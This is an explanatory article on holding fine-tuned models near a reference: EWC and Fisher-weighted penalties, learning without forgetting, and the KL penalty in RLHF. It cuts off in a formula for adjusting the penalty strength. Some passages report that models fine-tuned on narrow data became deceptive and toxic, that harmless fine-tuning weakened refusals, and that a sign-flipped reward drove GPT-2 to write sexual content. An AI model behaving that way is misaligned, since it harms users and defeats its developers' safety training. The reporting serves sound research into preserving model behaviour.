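# Anchoring a model's weights or its outputs: from learning without forgetting to the KL penalty in RLHF

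## Two ways to hold a model near its starting point

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, while a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. During training, an algorithm combines the network's errors into a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to an already trained network, usually with a smaller and narrower set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general chatbot on contracts, and AI companies fine-tune their own raw language models to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

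The loss on the new examples contains no term for what the network did before. Training therefore changes weights that an earlier task relied on to fit the new examples, and performance on the earlier task falls. Researchers call this "catastrophic" forgetting because it can be so fast and complete. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks, but by 1990 McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, had shown that the changes do not cancel out, even after a little training on new data. The same network learns both tasks if the examples alternate between them, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

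The usual measure of forgetting on a single task is the network's best past accuracy minus its present accuracy (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*). In a language model, such averages can hide forgetting, because newly gained facts offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. It also corrects for guessing, because two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% "forgetting" between them. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, it reports mostly low to moderate losses, with larger ones on questions about culture and general knowledge. That is far less forgetting than the earlier literature would suggest.

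The obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix the old training data back in, which researchers call replay. Replay takes extra computation and requires the old data, which someone who only downloaded the model seldom has. They can, however, keep a copy of the model.

### The general form of an anchor

An anchor uses that copy. It adds a second term to the loss, which grows as the network moves away from where it started:

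total loss(θ) = new loss(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ*)

Here θ are the weights being trained, and θ* are the weights of the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the network before fine-tuning. D measures the distance between the two models, and λ sets how strongly the trained model is pulled toward the reference. Designing an anchor requires choosing what D measures, which inputs to measure it on, and how large λ should be.

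The most direct D compares the weights. A weight anchor measures how far they have moved, and the simplest version, the plain L2 anchor, sums the squared movement of every weight and treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises movement more heavily for weights that the old task appears to depend on more. An output anchor leaves the weights free and compares what the two models produce for the same input. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses one to train the network to keep reproducing the old model's output probabilities on the new task's inputs. The KL-to-reference term is also an output anchor. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer, and it penalises the model as its response probabilities drift from those of the reference model. A feature anchor compares activations,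 the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output. Much of the literature calls weight anchoring parameter regularisation and output anchoring functional regularisation.

A model can be close to its starting point by one of these distances and far from it by the other. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs, while a small change to one sensitive weight can alter the outputs a great deal. The two distances are still related. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, a 2026 paper on collapse in continual learning, points out that LwF indirectly restrains the weights on which the old predictions strongly depend, without estimating which weights those are.

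A plain L2 anchor needs no inputs. EWC needs some to estimate which weights matter, and an output anchor needs them throughout training to compare the two models' outputs. Van de Ven and colleagues list several candidates for these anchor inputs. Random patterns work reasonably well on simple problems. The new task's own inputs are already available and tend to work when they resemble the old ones (if both are natural photographs, say), but in general nothing guarantees that they suit the old task. A third option is a few well-chosen examples from the old task, if any were kept. They consider how best to choose anchor inputs a largely open question.

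When λ is zero, the anchor vanishes and training is ordinary fine-tuning; when λ is very large, the network stays where it is and learns nothing. This trade-off between stability and plasticity makes a bare report of "less forgetting" hard to interpret, because a network with 100% accuracy on the old task and 0% on the new one has not forgotten anything. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with two methods that restrain a language model without a penalty term: averaging its weights with those of the original, and confining the update to a small number of added weights. Both reduced forgetting but gave up some of the gain on the new domain. A fair comparison between two anchors has to hold that gain roughly equal, because otherwise the one with less forgetting may simply be the one that restrains the model more.

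### KL divergence in both directions

Comparing outputs means comparing probability distributions, and the standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. Write P(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an outcome y, and Q(y) for the probability that the trained model gives it. Then

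forward KL = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

reverse KL = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

Forward and reverse KL both average the logarithm of a ratio of the two models' probabilities, but forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs and reverse KL averages over the trained model's outputs.

Suppose a prompt has two possible outcomes, refusing and answering. The reference model refuses 90% of the time, and the fine-tuned model refuses 50% of the time. Forward KL is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Reverse KL is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. Now suppose fine-tuning had instead raised the refusal rate to 99.9%.

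| Trained model refuses | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 90% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.367 | 0.100 |

The two changes are almost equally large by forward KL, but by reverse KL the drift towards answering is five times as large as the drift towards refusing. If the model stopped answering altogether, forward KL would be infinite, while reverse KL would be only 0.105. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for dropping something that the reference model sometimes did, whereas reverse KL heavily penalizes it for taking up something that the reference model hardly ever did. Under reverse KL, narrowing the range of behaviour adds only a small penalty. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

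Which direction of KL works better depends on the purpose. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL when training a small language model on mathematics, and suggests this is probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than mathematical reasoning requires. This is evidence about learning the new task and has little bearing on which direction keeps more of the old behaviour.

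The figures in the table are for a single prompt. An output anchor averages such figures over its anchor inputs, so a prompt outside that set adds nothing to the penalty, however much the model's behaviour on it has changed.

### Capabilities and dispositions

So far "what the model did before" has meant performance on earlier tasks, which leaves out much of what people care about in a language model they talk to. A capability is something a model can do, such as solving an equation when asked, and a benchmark score measures it. A disposition is what a model tends to do across a range of situations, including ones that neither its further training nor the anchor covers. Examples include whether it refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty, flatters the user, or writes at length.

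More capability is generally better, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call dispositions propensities and build their measurements around this difference. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless or timid system chooses wrongly, though it may be able to do the multiplication. The experiments pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of such traits, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

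A retained benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of retained dispositions. The benchmark measures whether the model can produce a right answer, and a model whose style or values have changed may do so just as well. Thede and colleagues tested separately what models can do when prompted well and what they do by default. After instruction fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general data, Llama models had lost 4.3% of their original score for knowledge and skills, while their verbosity had fallen by 35.8%. Gemma models lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills and 54.9% in their willingness to attempt underspecified requests. Some of these changes may not be losses. A lawyer may well prefer short answers, and Thede and colleagues caution that some changes reflect trade-offs that depend on the application. Anchoring involves a similar trade-off, because it preserves a model's bad habits along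 with its good ones.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found a starker gap between capability scores and behaviour. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for instance on insecure code or incorrect advice, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and toxic language, on prompts outside the subject of the training, and tested the models on science questions, arithmetic and instruction following. Gemma-3-12B improved by 1.3 percentage points on the capability tests, but its rate of bad behaviour rose, on average, 22% of the way from its original level to the worst possible level. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1.7 points of capability and moved 31% of the way. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with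 good answers produced almost no such shift, so the content of the answers caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

These figures support only cautious conclusions. The datasets were chosen because they do damage, and each combination of model and dataset had a single training run. The share of coherent answers also fell (by 14 points for Gemma-3-12B), which leaves a smaller and possibly skewed set of answers to judge. Two of the newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed little, by 8% and 0.1% respectively.

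Harmless data can have a similar but milder effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety behaviour of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *DataShield* (2026) found that after benign fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly separable activations, but the models were more inclined to comply.

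A model's score can also drop because its habits have changed, even if it still knows the facts being tested. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

In principle, there are arguments for either kind of anchor as the better way to preserve what a model was disposed to do. Dispositions show in outputs, so an output anchor measures them directly, whereas a weight anchor depends on an estimate of which weights matter. Van de Ven and colleagues consider that estimate very hard to get right, and suggest that working with outputs may be more effective for this reason. But dispositions extend to situations that nobody listed in advance, and an output anchor compares the models only on its anchor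 inputs, leaving them free to diverge elsewhere. Holding the weights still restrains behaviour in those situations too, because the same weights shape the response to every input. Which anchor works better depends on how far agreement on the anchor inputs carries over to other inputs, and on how closely any practical measure of weight movement tracks a change in behaviour.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these points, some more directly than others. Derivations can establish how the two distances relate, at least for small movements. Experiments on image classifiers allow tightly controlled comparisons but typically measure accuracy, which is a capability rather than a disposition. Experiments on language models are closer to actual use but harder to control. Measurements of drift show which kind of change accompanies forgetting, but this correlation does not prove that penalising the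 change would prevent forgetting. Tests of safety behaviour under further training measure a disposition directly. Distillation experiments, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities on a chosen set of inputs, bear on the coverage argument because they can show what such matching transmits beyond those inputs.

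## Penalties on changing important weights

A large network can perform equally well with many different settings of its weights, so a good solution for a new task probably exists close to the old weights, provided that training can move the weights that matter little to the old task. A weight anchor can exploit this by holding the important weights more firmly than the rest. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC on this basis in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that the old task depends on, and they derive the stiffness from a statistical argument.

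### Deriving EWC

Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B without A's data. In Bayesian terms, training searches for the most probable weights given the data, and Bayes' rule allows the two datasets to enter one after the other:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The left side measures how probable the weights θ are given both datasets. On the right, log p(B | θ) is the negative of the ordinary loss on task B. The other term, log p(θ | A), is the log of the posterior from task A, the distribution over weights given A's data, which serves as the prior for task B. Anyone who knew this posterior could train on B alone and still find the best weights for both tasks.

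Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation. Training on A ended near a minimum of −log p(θ | A), where the slope is zero. Close to its minimum a smooth function looks like a bowl, and its second derivatives describe the bowl's shape. If d is the movement of the weights away from the reference model, then

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ · dᵀ H d + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow in the directions that A's data constrain tightly and wide in the others.

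The Hessian is expensive to compute. If training stopped short of a true minimum, it can also curve downwards in some directions, and a penalty built on it would then reward movement. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, writes out the step that avoids both problems. When the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is approximately N times the Fisher information matrix, where N is the number of training examples, plus a term for the prior held before task A, which EWC ignores. The Fisher matrix requires only first derivatives and never curves downwards. Its diagonal entry for weight i is

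Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ )²

over inputs x from the old task and outputs y drawn from the old model's own predictions. Fᵢ is large when a nudge to the weight changes the output probabilities a great deal, and for small movements the Fisher matrix gives the KL divergence between the old and new outputs.

The full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, or 4 × 10¹⁸ entries for a model with two billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal. It therefore ignores interactions, and penalises two weights whose changes cancel each other out as though each had moved alone. With an adjustable strength λ in place of N, the loss becomes

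total loss(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · dᵢ²

Suppose two weights both start at 0 and have Fisher values of 9 and 0.1 on the old task. The new loss for each is ½(1 − θ)², which pulls both towards 1. Each weight settles at 1/(1 + λF), where this pull balances the penalty's pull back towards 0. A plain L2 anchor sets every F to 1.

| Anchor | First weight (F = 9) | Second weight (F = 0.1) | New loss remaining | Estimated rise in old loss |
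|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.55 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Plain L2, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Plain L2, λ = 1.77 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

At the same λ, the plain L2 anchor learns more of the new task but does much more damage to the old one. The bottom row uses a higher λ for plain L2, so that both anchors learn the new task equally well. Plain L2 still does about seven times as much damage, because it applies half its restraint to a weight that hardly matters to the old task. The Fisher-weighted anchor's advantage depends entirely on the Fisher values being right, which this example guarantees by construction.

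Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They trained it on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with its own fixed scrambling of the image pixels. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. With a plain L2 anchor, it retained much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and retained the first. They also trained a single network on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total score over ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks.

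To find out why the method fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher values directly by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values do carry information about importance. But noise restricted to directions that the Fisher estimate implied would have no effect did just as much harm as noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This is a serious flaw in an anchor because it leaves those weights free to move.

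### Other measures of importance

Synaptic Intelligence measures each weight's importance during training on the old task. At each step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the change lowered the loss. It adds up these estimates over the run and divides the sum by the square of the weight's total change, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. A weight that lowered the loss a great deal while changing very little therefore gets a strong penalty on later changes. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) point out in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* that this method requires recording gradients and weight changes during the original training. Someone who downloads a finished model has no such record.

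Memory Aware Synapses can be applied to a model that has already been trained, and it needs inputs but no correct answers. It measures how strongly the size of the network's output vector responds to each weight. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies a weakness in the version that uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A strongly negative logit has a large magnitude, so the weights behind it look important, even though the probability of that class is practically zero and would stay there if the logit moved. The penalty then protects weights that the old task does not need, which hinders learning the new task.

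The plain L2 anchor penalizes changes to all pretrained weights equally, so it does not require estimates of their importance. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed it in 2018 for fine-tuning image networks and called it L2-SP, for "starting point". Ordinary training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. L2-SP pulls the weights towards their pretrained values instead. Treating the weights equally avoids errors in estimating importance, but it also ignores any information the old data could provide about which weights matter.

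Weighting the penalty by importance seems to help, at least on image tasks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compared EWC with a version that penalises changes to every weight equally on three continual-learning set-ups, and EWC's Fisher values did significantly better. The paper also tested a substitute that needs no extra computation. Common optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, already keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient to set step sizes. These averages did slightly better than the Fisher values when used to measure importance. Only a developer who kept the optimiser's state can use them, because a model's published weights do not include it.

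### Errors in the Fisher estimate

Fᵢ is defined using outputs sampled from the model's own predictions. Many programs use the correct label from the dataset instead, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found five ways of calculating the Fisher in use and noted that papers rarely describe their calculation. He compared the five on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks of two classes each, and ran each variant 30 times.

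| Calculation of the Fisher values | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, every possible label on all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, on 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical, recorded label only | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, whole batches at once | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

All five variants beat ordinary training by a wide margin, and they differ little from one another once each has its best λ. However, the best λ for the batched version can be orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one, because the batched version adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring. Gradients of +3 and −3 have an average square of 9, but their sum squared is 0. Two popular software libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, calculate the Fisher values with the batched version, so van de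 Ven suspects that it is the most common method, and he warns against copying a λ from another paper. He advises reducing the number of examples before resorting to a less exact calculation. The exact version is hardly practical for a language model, since it needs a separate gradient for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, but it is still possible to sample tokens from the model's own predictions.

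A more fundamental problem is that Fisher values shrink when the old model is confident. In a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the correct value, 1 or 0. As the prediction approaches certainty, this difference approaches zero, which shrinks the Fisher value of every weight that affects the logit.

Suppose a single score determines the probability p that a chatbot refuses a prompt. The true Fisher value for that score is p(1 − p). If the recorded answer is a refusal, the empirical value is (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 both equal 0.25, but at p = 0.99 the true value is 0.0099 and the empirical value is 0.0001. EWC therefore gives the least protection to the behaviors the model is most confident in, and using the empirical value weakens that protection much further. The small values correctly reflect that a slight change to the weights barely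 affects a 99% refusal rate. But fine-tuning can change the weights much more, and curvature measured at the old weights doesn't show whether a larger change would sharply reduce the refusal rate.

Liu and Chang respond by reversing the sign of the logits while computing importance, so that confident correct predictions yield large gradients. They tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model learned 100 classes and then five more groups of 20, without access to old images. Final accuracy over all classes was 9.7% with EWC, 7.5% with Synaptic Intelligence, 25.5% with Memory Aware Synapses and 38.2% with their correction. The EWC baseline may be weaker than necessary, since they worked in PyCIL, one of the two libraries that van de Ven names as using the batched calculation. Their experiment on a model that answers questions about images is more convincing, because the model learned new tasks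 almost equally well with EWC and with the corrected version. After training on four tasks in a row, it had lost 91% of its gain on the second task with EWC and 27% with the corrected version.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to a more general cause. The empirical Fisher counts each old example in proportion to the squared size of its loss gradient, so examples the model gets badly wrong dominate. In a toy network trained with 5% of its labels flipped, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. Dividing each example's contribution by its squared gradient size reduced their share to about 5%. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, the correction raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), with λ chosen on separate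 data. It made no appreciable difference on a language benchmark under the same procedure, so the problem may matter less there, or other errors may outweigh it.

### Several old tasks, and the cost of storage

The discussion so far has assumed one old task and one new one, as in a single fine-tuning run, but language models usually go through several stages of training. The original EWC paper suggests keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objected that this counts the earliest data twice. The network learned task B while anchored to its weights from task A, so the weights after B already reflect A.

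An example with a single weight shows how separate penalties can favour an earlier task. Suppose the loss for task A is lowest at 0 and the loss for task B is lowest at 1, both with a curvature of one. Training on B with an anchor at 0 ends at 0.5, which also minimises the combined loss of the two tasks. When task C arrives, separate penalties at 0 and 0.5 pull the weight towards 0.25, which favours A. Huszár's derivation gives one penalty centred on the latest weight, 0.5, with the two Fisher values added. In this example, that penalty reproduces the combined loss of A and B exactly. He notes that tuning λ separately for each task can hide the bias.

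The inventors of EWC defended separate penalties in a published reply, arguing that they work in practice. Later researchers have often preferred the single penalty, known as online EWC, which sometimes includes a factor that gradually reduces old importance values. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) calls it the more mathematically sound variant, and van de Ven used it for his comparison. In Liu and Chang's Tiny-ImageNet experiment, online EWC reached 27.0%, compared with 9.7% for the original.

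Online EWC also keeps storage constant as tasks are added, whereas separate penalties require another set of weights and Fisher values for each task. It still stores three numbers for every weight: its current value, its old value and its importance. For two billion weights at two bytes per number, the old values and importances take up about 8 gigabytes. Anchoring outputs also requires the old weights and, unlike EWC, requires running the old model on the anchor inputs.

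Training fewer weights can reduce the burden. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original network and learns a correction to each large weight matrix, formed as the product of two thin matrices. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) combines EWC with LoRA. Low-rank corrections already limit how the weights can change, so any retention could come from that limit, the EWC penalty, or both.

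### Which data should define importance?

In the digit experiments, the old task was a specific dataset. A pretrained language model learned from a large collection of text that its developer has usually not released, and then from further training on instructions and preferences. To apply EWC, one has to choose a sample of text to represent all of this. Choosing the right text is harder than collecting enough of it. Van de Ven lost only 0.3 points by using 500 images instead of the full training set, but a weight that matters only for situations missing from the sample will look unimportant.

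Šliogeris and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, to decide which weights of a Gemma model to protect. MMLU is a natural choice for preserving academic knowledge, but its questions reveal little about how the model declines a dangerous request or responds to a distressed user. The researchers acknowledge that the choice still needs a theoretical justification.

A language model can also generate the sample used to estimate its Fisher values. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that regularising on pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and that text generated by the model can effectively replace that data, even after instruction training. Most of its experiments used very small models, of up to 46 million weights, and they used generated text during training, not to estimate Fisher values. Still, the result suggests that a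 model's own output is a reasonable substitute for unavailable data. Generated text also suits the true Fisher, which is defined using outputs drawn from the model. For a particular disposition, one could collect prompts that elicit it and generate the responses with the old model.

Better sampling has limits because EWC, as Wiest observes, compresses an old task into one average, taken at the old weights and then fixed, which can hide sensitivity confined to a subset of inputs. A behaviour that appears on one prompt in a thousand contributes roughly a thousandth of the importance it would have in a sample devoted to it. Coverage is thus a problem for EWC as well as for output anchors, but a milder one, since a strong penalty on changing a shared weight also limits changes to behaviour that nobody sampled.

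### EWC on language models

Šliogeris and colleagues give the fullest account of applying EWC to all the weights of a language model. They took the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with two billion weights and continued its training on a tenth of the Lithuanian web text in a large public collection. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 10¹² and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian. Each run took about four hours on eight H100 processors.

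Without EWC, accuracy dropped substantially, often below the original level even in Lithuanian. When the penalty strength λ was above roughly 10¹¹, the model hardly changed. Between these extremes, EWC countered the loss of English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved Lithuanian performance on five. School mathematics is a useful test of forgetting because the Lithuanian web text contains hardly any of it, and the model kept its mathematical ability only when λ exceeded about a million.

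One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU, the source of the importance values, so only six are independent tests. More seriously, the experiment did not compare the method with a plain L2 anchor or any other method. It shows that anchoring the weights can protect a language model while it learns something new, but not that the Fisher values were responsible. The tests mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, and did not measure whether the model still behaved like the same assistant.

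Wiest tested EWC on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, using three tasks in sequence from TRACE, a continual-learning benchmark for language models. EWC raised the final average score from 0.576 to 0.597 and cut forgetting by a third, from 0.114 to 0.076. A variant that counts old examples more heavily when they differ from those already counted scored 0.627, with forgetting of 0.005. These figures compare the best configuration of each method, and such comparisons tend to favor methods with more settings to adjust.

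EWC did much worse in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which continued a model's pretraining on medical text. EWC reduced forgetting but severely impaired medical learning. The paper's own method, which uses Fisher information to select training texts instead of restraining weights, led to less forgetting and better medical learning than EWC. Too large a λ could explain EWC's result, and EWC was only a baseline in this comparison.

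Such baselines are hard to judge because λ has no common scale. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) sets it to 0.5 for EWC, while the useful values for Gemma ranged from a hundred into the billions. Both may be reasonable, since Fisher values vary enormously with the model, the data and how they are calculated. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) reports that rescaling each task's Fisher values to an average of one would have changed the effective strength of its anchor by several orders of magnitude. A published λ is therefore almost meaningless without the Fisher values it multiplies. A poor result for EWC on a language model is evidence against the method only if the experimenters searched a wide range of strengths.

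## Penalties on changing outputs: distillation and the KL term in RLHF

Output anchors need no estimate of which weights matter. The two best-known are LwF, which lets an image classifier learn new labels without losing its old ones, and the KL-to-reference term in RLHF, which limits how far a language model can change to increase a reward that may be flawed.

### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, consider a network whose tasks share every layer except the last. Suppose it recognises 1,000 kinds of object and now has to learn types of indoor scene, and nobody kept the original photographs of objects. LwF then has four steps:

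1. Run each scene photograph through the old network and record its probabilities for the 1,000 object labels.
2. Add an output for each type of scene, with random starting weights.
3. Freeze the existing weights and train only the new outputs until they stop improving.
4. Train all the weights together on a loss that combines the scene labels with the recorded object probabilities.

Apart from ordinary weight decay, the loss in the last step is

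total loss = L_new + λ · L_old, with L_old = −Σ p′ᵢ · ln q′ᵢ

L_new is the usual classification loss on the scene labels. In L_old, p′ᵢ comes from the recorded probability of object label i, and q′ᵢ from the probability that the network gives it now. The prime marks a softening step, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Li and Hoiem set the temperature T to 2, which means taking square roots. If the old network gave a picture of a living room probabilities of 0.90 for "sofa", 0.09 for "lamp" and 0.01 for "bookcase", softening turns these into 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The unlikely labels then count for more in the loss, and their probabilities help indicate which classes the network treats as similar.

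Hinton and colleagues devised this distillation loss to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one. LwF applies it between a network and its own earlier version. L_old differs from the forward KL between the softened outputs only by a constant, so training on either is equivalent. Li and Hoiem also tried absolute differences, squared differences and unsoftened probabilities, with very similar results. They concluded that preserving the old outputs is important but the exact measure of similarity is not.

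"Learning without Forgetting" (LwF) argues that if the network still gave exactly the same outputs on every relevant image, its accuracy on the old task could not change. The paper also describes LwF as an approximation to training on both tasks together, in which the new images and the old network's responses to them replace the missing data. It constrains outputs rather than weights because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. The method adds little computation, since each image passes through the shared layers once and is used for both parts of the loss.

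LwF does not cover "every relevant image" because it penalizes changes to the old outputs only on the new task's images, which Li and Hoiem admit may be a poor sample of the old task's. They had no bound on how much old accuracy the method would preserve when the two sets of images differ, and listed finding one as future work. They included handwritten digits as a new task because they expected LwF to do badly there. Digits look nothing like photographs of objects, and the probabilities that an object classifier assigns to a digit give little information about how it tells a dog from a wolf. Accuracy on the old task did fall considerably, as it also did when a network trained on places had to learn species of birds.

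Another group independently developed an almost identical method but concluded that preserving the old task required keeping its data. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from networks trained on more than a million images and added tasks with five or six thousand, whereas the other group started from a small dataset and added a large one. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on a narrow dataset more closely resembles Li and Hoiem's set-up. Li and Hoiem also suggest storing some unlabelled images that represent the old tasks, which would improve the anchor inputs without requiring old labels.

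*In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) extends the method to a series of tasks by adding one distillation loss for each earlier output layer. Before each new task, Li and Hoiem use the current network to record the old outputs on the new images. By the third task, the recorded probabilities for the first come from a network that has already drifted, so the distillation loss preserves that drift too.

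### From KL control to RLHF

A classifier's output probabilities can be compared one by one, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list, so an anchor on its responses has to work from samples. The standard anchor comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a given behaviour.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered and often got stuck on one note, so they trained it further with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key. The rules were an incomplete account of good music, and the network had learned much from real songs that no rule mentioned. To retain this, they kept a frozen copy of it and maximised

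average of r / c − KL(Q ‖ P)

Here r is the reward for a melody, P is the frozen reference model, Q is the model in training, and the KL is the reverse one, averaged over Q's melodies. The constant c does the job of β in later work. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the objective splits into a sum in which each note earns

rₜ / c + ln P(noteₜ) − ln Q(noteₜ)

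given the notes before it. The ln P part favours notes that the reference model considered likely. The −ln Q part favours variety, and without it the best policy would always play the same note in the same position.

A network trained on the rewards alone chose notes to which the reference model gave a typical probability of about 0.026, no higher than for notes picked at random from the 38 options. Every version that included the reference model's probabilities in training stayed closer to that model. Training with this anchor still reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost nothing.

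Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written rules with human judgement. They worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million weights. Given an excerpt from a novel, the model wrote a short continuation, and people chose the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and to express them as a score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning then maximised

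R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( Q(y | x) / P(y | x) )

The average of the subtracted term over the trained model's responses is β times the reverse KL from the reference model. The term is again a sum of log ratios, one per token.

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for this term. It keeps the responses varied. It keeps them similar to the original GPT-2's text, which the reward model learned from, because that model's scores for very different text may be meaningless. It also keeps them coherent and on topic, which the labellers did not have to judge because their instructions covered only style. Ziegler and colleagues do not list preserving the model's abilities or habits on other tasks as a purpose.

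Without the KL term, the paper's samples turned into gibberish. A model trained only on a score for positive sentiment produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding a bonus for variety, with no reference model, produced different gibberish. The ln P part of the penalty, which ties the text to what GPT-2 would have written, evidently kept it readable.

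Fluent text can still have terrible content, as the team discovered by accident. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally lead to nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language while being trained to get the lowest possible human ratings. The team had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The KL penalty had preserved GPT-2's fluency but not its tendency to continue an innocent passage innocently, although this was a single accident with an extreme reward.

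### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward so that the reference model's responses had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives β a more stable meaning than EWC's λ. Even so, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and let β adjust:

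e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

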